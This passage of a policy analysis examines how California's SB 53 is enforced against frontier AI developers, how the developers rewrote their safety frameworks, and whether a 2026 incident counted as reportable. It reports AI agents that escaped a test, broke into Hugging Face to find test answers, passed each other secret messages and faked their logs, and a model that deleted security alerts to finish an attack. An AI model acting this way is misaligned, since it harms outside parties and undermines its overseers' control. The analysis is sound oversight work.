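As of 5 December 2026, federal law has not displaced any of the three state frontier laws. Congress has not passed a preemption statute, no court has accepted the administration's theories, and the executive order, the commission's proposed statement and the accord cannot override a state law on their own. SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer can still face a penalty in California if it ignores its published framework, hoping that Congress will soon replace the state's law.

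## Alleged breaches of published frameworks and how they are enforced

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by skipping safeguards its own safety framework required. The law had been in force for less than six weeks. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). As of 5 December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not announced that he was seeking a penalty under SB 53 from any developer.

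### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates models on three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

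For such a model, a table in the framework requires security controls and protections against misuse by customers. It also requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have the misalignment safeguards.

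The dispute is over a phrase in the next column of the same table, which describes the danger. OpenAI warns there that a model able to get around OpenAI's monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI reads the phrase to mean that the safeguards are required only if a model also has this autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not, so it concluded that the framework did not require the safeguards.

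OpenAI raised the problem itself on the day of the release. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described the company's own wording as "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in later versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Calvin has the better argument on the text. The column that lists the safeguards has no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability as one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that a model is safe from misalignment. That suggests OpenAI should establish a model's limited autonomy during the safeguards review and can't use it as a reason to skip the review. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a misalignment safeguards report whenever a model is High in any of the three categories.

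OpenAI could answer that this entry appears under the heading "potential response", that the table calls its safeguards "guidelines", and that a safeguard makes little sense without the danger it is meant to prevent. A judge might accept these arguments, but would have to read the framework in OpenAI's favor.

### Whether the model was autonomous enough

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company complied with its framework only if its model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the model lacked this autonomy.

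The system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model triggered security alerts that blocked it from finishing, then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and completed the attack. US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.

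However, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one test by the security company Irregular. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a low rate of covert behaviour but much greater skill at sabotage than in earlier models. It cautioned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do.

OpenAI's tests fall well short of showing that the model couldn't have carried out a major attack on its own, though none of this proves that it could have. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of that use, because it ran after the fact and could not stop the model from doing harm. If Calvin's reading is correct, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach.

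The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model for the dangers of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning the model a risk tier from one to three for each.

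The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three system cards do not mention the tiers and have no sections matching the four dangers.

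OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control as a separate category. This gap matters more because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment.

This allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, since a reader can see whether a system card contains a tier without judging how autonomous the model is. OpenAI's best defence may be that it promised to assign the tiers but not to publish them. It might have assigned them in the confidential reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office under the Code. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases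 a model, so the defence would be weaker if OpenAI had assessed loss of control and left out the results.

### What the state would have to prove

To win a penalty for breaking a framework, the Attorney General would have to show four things:

1. the framework contained a definite commitment;
2. the commitment applied to the model in question;
3. the company broke it;
4. evidence of the breach exists that the state can obtain.

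Many promises in frameworks are too vague to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of 12 companies' documents, found many elements missing or under-specified. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and says its examples of safeguards are not a definitive checklist. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model helped to kill 200 people, that would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall below the level of harm that OpenAI's framework addresses.

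The state also has to identify which document is binding. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Now that it has published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it could argue that some promises in the older document are voluntary. That argument is harder to make about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released three months before it published the newer framework.

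The *Preparedness Framework* gives OpenAI discretion over whether a commitment applied to a particular model. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by "holistic judgment", so a model that scores well on the tests can still be judged below the threshold. The framework also doesn't define "large-scale" internal deployment, so a company could let 500 engineers use a model and call that a limited trial.

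OpenAI could also point out that it never found GPT-5.3-Codex to be High, and only treated it that way as a precaution because it could not rule that out. This defence would be weak, because OpenAI wrote in the system card that the classification activated the associated safeguards.

A commitment to a result is easier to enforce than a commitment to make a decision. If OpenAI had promised that no High model would run inside the company without live monitoring, its own description of its monitoring would have shown whether it broke that promise. Instead, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendation. If the group met, considered the evidence and made a poor decision, the company probably still followed its framework.

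The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. The state would learn from the announcement that OpenAI had invoked the exception, but outsiders would struggle to check the company's judgement about risk.

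OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report for GPT-5.3-Codex. It withheld details that might help attackers, which is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell what else the full report contains. OpenAI's framework allows it to redact or summarize results to protect intellectual property as well as safety. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no automatic right to the full report, although the state can use its general subpoena power.

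If a company never ran a test, there may be no document to find. The Midas Project was able to make its case against OpenAI largely because OpenAI acknowledged the ambiguous wording and the limits of its monitoring in its system card. It would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had simply declared its safeguards sufficient. SB 53's ban on misleading statements discourages false declarations, but it does not require a company to disclose doubts about how it interprets its own rules.

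### A fine worth ten minutes of revenue

Each violation of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026. At that rate, about $95,000 a minute, the maximum fine for one violation equals roughly ten and a half minutes of revenue.

Even if a court counted several violations, the total fine would be small relative to the company's revenue. In the dispute over risk tiers, a court might find one violation for each of the three releases, or one for each of the 12 missing tiers. Twelve maximum fines would total $12 million, or just over two hours of revenue. The law also ties the fine to the severity of the violation, so a court might well order less.

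A company deciding whether to keep a promise would also consider the chance of losing in court. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the state has an independent 70% chance of proving each of the four points. It would win about 24% of the time, and the expected fine for one violation would be at most $240,000. Suppose also that a new model would add 5% to OpenAI's revenue and that building the missing safeguard would take a week. Waiting would cost about $48 million in sales, 200 times the expected fine. Sales are not profit, and some customers would buy the model a week later anyway, but the lost profit would still be much larger than the expected fine.

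A company that looked only at the fine would therefore often do better by breaking its promise.

### Other reasons to keep a promise

The Attorney General has stronger tools in older laws. At the end of September 2026, the California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI during a formal investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face by the company's models, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

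On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. A published promise can therefore matter in court even without SB 53, if a company uses it to attract customers and then breaks it.

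Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes as risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Either order could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fine. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

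Attorneys general elsewhere can use similar laws. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a letter in which several attorneys general told OpenAI it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. California had also gained some influence over OpenAI in October 2025, when Bonta's office reviewed the company's restructuring plan and secured concessions that he said would ensure it prioritized safety.

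The EU can impose much larger fines. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the Code of Practice, so a failure to assign the promised tiers could also be a matter for the AI Office. The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

Employees may be the most likely to notice when a company violates its published framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a possible violation internally and request, within some limits, a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. An engineer who never tested a model could therefore find out that the company had skipped a safeguard. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff who work on critical risks, so this engineer would have to rely on weaker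 general laws.

Concern for its reputation seems to have had some effect on OpenAI, which answered both allegations publicly. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which choose their own plans and then have to follow them and be honest about them. But OpenAI still omitted the risk tiers a few months after the February allegation.

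Investors and customers could apply more pressure than they seem to have so far, but only if somebody discovers a breach. A bank that buys access to a model could require compliance with the framework in its contract, and sue or cancel if the developer broke the framework. An investor has little reason to worry about a $1 million fine, but would care about a court order that delayed a major release.

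### Who checks

Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized SB 53 for giving the state no systematic way to verify compliance, and expected enforcement to depend largely on the press and whistleblowers. The first year has mostly supported its view that the state would need outsiders to find breaches. Both allegations came from a small nonprofit that compared OpenAI's documents with one another, and the state sued after a break-in that OpenAI says it learned about from the victim.

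Even a formal investigation may not produce the records the state wants. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the office. The state did obtain OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

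Defenders of SB 53 reply that the law was a starting point, and that legislators can add requirements for evidence and audits as they learn what is missing. California has begun to do this with its 2026 laws on independent assessors and auditors, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

An audit would have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could have asked for the misalignment safeguards report and quickly found out whether one existed. The auditor could not have settled what "in conjunction with" meant, but might have caught the problem before the release. If the auditor had also been required to flag unclear passages, as in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, OpenAI might have had to defend or fix its wording before it had a model ready to sell.

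Audits would make a fine more likely but not larger. Even if an auditor proved every breach, the expected fine in the invented example would rise from $240,000 to at most $1 million, a small fraction of the $48 million in sales that OpenAI would lose by waiting.

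## How developers rewrote their frameworks and what reviewers found

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies were revising these documents long before the law made them binding. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, replaced it in April 2025 and began rewriting it again in August 2026. Some changes fixed rules that had worked badly, while others removed or softened promises that would have been burdensome to keep.

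### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic called the levels in its original policy AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic later described the policy more firmly, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

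The commitment always had an exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

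The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records smaller changes from the same period. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and allowed six months of model improvements between full assessments instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

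Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. Fixed tests do become outdated, and it found that the three-month schedule had led staff to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. The change on insiders is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people were more likely to get help with weapons by tricking a model than by stealing it. That may be true, but when a company relaxes a standard just as it has to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether it did so because it learned something or because it was going to fall short.

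Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delays only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Stronger safeguards for later models | Commitments, unless a rival lacked equivalent safeguards | Recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
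| Protection against theft by governments | Required at a later safety level | An industry recommendation |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level researcher | A model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level, plus published goals that are "not hard commitments" |

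Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

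Suppose Anthropic, a careful rival and a careless rival all have highly capable models. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival is careless. So Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in the situation that would probably worry people most. In a third commitment, Anthropic says it will try to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted at similar cost, but it explicitly warns that it might not delay a model to do so.

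Anthropic partly responded to this gap in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other cases too. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where its commitments don't require it. This gives some indication of the company's intentions, but it could hardly break a promise only to consider pausing.

In exchange, Anthropic promised in version 3.0 to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The reports would cover some models that it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promised that outsiders would review about once a year whether it had followed the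 policy's main procedures. It originally planned to show the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but by July it guaranteed this to only 200 employees and gave the others a lightly redacted version.

### Whether Anthropic was right to drop it

Anthropic (2026) justified the change in a post published with the new version. It had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly, and its tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone, since the research organization RAND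 had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable government hackers.

The policy also relies on an argument about competition. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a real problem, but the argument also depends on Anthropic being noticeably safer than whoever would overtake it. Outsiders would find that hard to check, however easily Anthropic believes it. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

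Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also rewrote its policy because the old one gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. If admitting this would force a company to stop work for months, its staff will be tempted to keep finding the evidence inconclusive. Any law that enforces a company's own thresholds creates the same temptation.

The strongest criticism is that a pause would have gotten governments' attention, because the company would have given up revenue over a model it thought was too dangerous. A Risk Report wouldn't get the same attention, even if it called the risk unacceptable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described Anthropic as basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

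Others felt misled. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". The commenter was replying to an admission that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and they thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty in 2026, but if informed readers never expected the industry's best-known promise to hold, that reflects poorly on frameworks in general.

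### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, gave each model a risk score and allowed its release only if the score was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version removed the "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI can now release a model with High capability once it decides that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

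OpenAI said that repeating its capability tests on the protected model had been a poor way to measure safeguards, and that it now wanted to assess each safeguard separately. This makes sense, because a model might refuse every question in a test and still answer when someone phrases the request more cleverly. But readers could compare a score with a fixed limit, whereas OpenAI's own committee and leaders judge what counts as "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concluded that the new version "isn't much of a commitment".

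OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. The 2023 version had set a Critical threshold for a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on certain beliefs. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its new criteria for severe harm and that it would rely on other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with much of this problem but thought OpenAI should still measure it.

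The most disputed addition was an exception that applies when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", provided that it stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

These conditions become easier to meet as the competitor gets more careless. If a rival has released a model with no safeguards, almost any safeguard would be more protective. The extra risk from a second dangerous model may also look small, since attackers can already use the first one. OpenAI presented the conditions as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, but they only require it to be more protective than the company it is responding to, even if other developers are more careful.

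### The Critical threshold and the rewrite of 2026

Under its strictest rule, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model with Critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability.

A model called Astra tested the rule in 2026:

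- **7 August:** OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. It slowed development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- **18 August:** It announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It also said it was rewriting the framework.
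- **28 August:** It restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements.
- **1 September:** It formally designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level.

OpenAI's reported two-week pause in training is some of the best evidence so far that a framework can change what a developer does. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pause at this threshold, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Anthropic, which had given up its own commitment six months earlier, took a different position that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

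However, OpenAI might have paused without any framework, because it had other reasons to stop. Its models had just broken into Hugging Face, and prominent safety experts had published a letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked the two-week pause to the break-in and described the pause as time to strengthen the company's training systems.

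Whether OpenAI did everything it had promised is also debatable. It paused certain training but continued smaller-scale work, so it did not fully halt development. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that it had set the new requirements by the time it did. But the framework update it had expected to finish first was still missing.

OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were now reaching thresholds it had imagined in a document mostly written in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It promised stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any major reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said it was still working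 on a framework to codify this.

The rewrite could therefore produce stricter rules, especially for unreleased models, but it could also replace the one clear instruction to halt with another appeal to the company's judgement. There was also some doubt about who would carry out the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

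### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two kinds of framework. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and explains in a footnote that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and kept it separate from the Preparedness Framework.

Whether the Responsible Scaling Policy is the framework that SB 53 makes binding could matter more than any single change of wording. The law had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. If the policy is not that framework, Anthropic did not have to justify the change to the state and would not have faced a penalty for breaking the old promise. The Attorney General could argue that a published plan for managing catastrophic risk counts as a framework whatever the company calls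 it, but no court has decided the question.

A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as human extinction, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a document written for one purpose may not suit the other. But having two documents also lets a company make ambitious promises in the one people read while keeping its legally enforceable commitments cautious. SB 53 limits this because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents.

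### Scores for the text and scores for conduct

Several groups of researchers have graded the companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies gave a numerical limit for the risk they would tolerate or said which capabilities would make them pause development.

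These scores depend on the standard used. Nuclear plant operators can estimate the chance of a meltdown from decades of data on pumps and valves. AI developers have no similar data, so a low score for missing numbers partly reflects an immature science. Comparing companies is more informative, because it shows that the weaker ones could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use.

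The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, grades companies more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel of experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, including their frameworks, risk assessments and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence. The panel relied on public information and the companies' survey answers, and another panel might well weigh the same evidence differently.

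Companies also seem to have become less open in the year before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies. The index also covers topics, such as training data, that have little to do with catastrophe, so a developer could score badly and still manage extreme risks well.

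All three studies mostly measure what companies write. Wang, Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

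A zero there means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Even so, the average suggests that outsiders often cannot confirm that companies have kept the promises they signed.

Evaluators with access inside the companies may provide better evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from within, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They could find out whether a safeguard described in a framework exists and works, which reviewers can't determine by grading the framework.

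### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

Companies were already weakening their commitments before California passed SB 53, when nobody could enforce them. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers did something similar, and OpenAI added its own exception for competitors that April. This makes it hard to show that SB 53 has caused companies to remove promises, although their lawyers have an obvious reason to remove those that a court could enforce.

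Anthropic's stated reasons for version 3.0 were competition, unclear tests and slow governments. It did not cite fear of a penalty, which a company might not admit to, but SB 53's penalty is too small to be a strong motive anyway. A more plausible cause is that the models improved, since a promise to stop at a distant threshold doesn't restrict a company until it gets close to that threshold.

The separate legal documents are the best sign that the law has had some effect. To test this, researchers could compare each company's two documents promise by promise. If definite commitments, such as running a named test before release, appeared only in the voluntary document, that would suggest that legal force discourages companies from making them. Researchers could also track changes before Illinois's audits begin in 2028. If large developers deleted the promises that are easiest to check in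 2027, and companies below the revenue threshold kept theirs, the law would be a likely cause. There are too few companies for such a comparison to be conclusive, and internal emails obtained in a lawsuit might settle the question faster.

The law might also have opposite effects on different companies, which an average score would not show. A developer with no framework now has to write one, so the weakest companies may promise more, while the most ambitious may promise less.

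Companies do not necessarily object to strict rules that also bind their rivals. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models still in training. That fits Anthropic's argument about competition. Unlike a framework that each company writes for itself, a shared rule removes the disadvantage of being the only careful company.

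### Disclosure laws for drinking water and restaurant menus

Other industries have had disclosure laws long enough for researchers to measure the results. In 1996 Congress required American water utilities to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of safety limits. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

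New York City's 2008 requirement that chain restaurants display calories achieved much less. *Calorie Labeling and Food Choices* (Elbel and colleagues, 2009) collected receipts from fast-food customers in poor neighbourhoods and found no detectable change in the calories they bought. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2011) used much more data, from Starbucks, and found that calories per purchase fell by 6%, or about 15 calories.

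Unlike AI transparency reports, the menus gave customers a single number that means the same thing in every restaurant, and customers saw it as they chose. If calorie counts barely changed what people ate, a long system card is unlikely to change which model a company buys. Diners also bear the consequences of a large meal themselves. A business that buys a coding model gets the benefit, but most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe are strangers to it.

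Most households have only one water supplier, so they couldn't respond to the water reports by switching. Utilities seem to have responded to the prospect of complaints and political pressure. AI developers face similar pressure, and OpenAI answered both public allegations that it had broken its framework.

But a regulator had set the limits that the utilities reported violating. A utility with too much lead in its water could improve its record only by fixing the water or, less honestly, by changing how it took samples. An AI developer that keeps breaking a promise in its framework can also improve its record by deleting the promise. AI laws would share the water law's advantage only if the state set some of the tests or limits itself, as Newsom proposed in November 2026.

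## The 2026 OpenAI break-in that California's law did not cover

California's SB 53 lists the incidents a developer must report, so a developer can't change that list as it can its own framework. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's servers. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident to the state.

### What happened and who disclosed it

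OpenAI was giving two models a cybersecurity test. The models ran as many agents, copies that each work through a task without supervision. Some agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet without permission, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test.

According to Mission Local, the agents also left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

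OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. Fortune reported it on 21 July, and OpenAI staff described the message boards at a security conference in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). Many of the other details come from a report published in late August by METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report therefore can't show whether OpenAI missed a chance to stop the agents earlier.

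Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within days. Other cases took longer to emerge. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two more. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

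### Three definitions that depend on harm

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them without permission, if this results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes true;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
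4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under certain conditions.

The first definition does not fit because the agents were looking for test answers, and the public accounts do not describe the theft of a frontier model's weights. Nobody is known to have died or been injured either, so the definition would not fit even if the agents had copied such weights.

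SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly broader version of this definition, under which property damage from stolen weights is enough. But that version only helps determine which employees the law protects, and does not expand what developers must report.

The second definition depends on the law's two tests for catastrophic risk, the kind of conduct and the scale of harm. The break-in probably met the first test in two ways, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and also evaded their developer's control. But it fell far short of the required scale of harm, such as $1 billion in property damage. The law counts damage to intangible property, which could include data, but it does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares, so that loss alone would not make an incident reportable, however large it was.

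The third definition seems the closest, because OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but it also requires death or bodily injury. Without that, it would not have applied no matter how many companies the agents broke into. If they had shut down a hospital's computers and the delay in treatment had hurt one patient, OpenAI would have had to report the incident.

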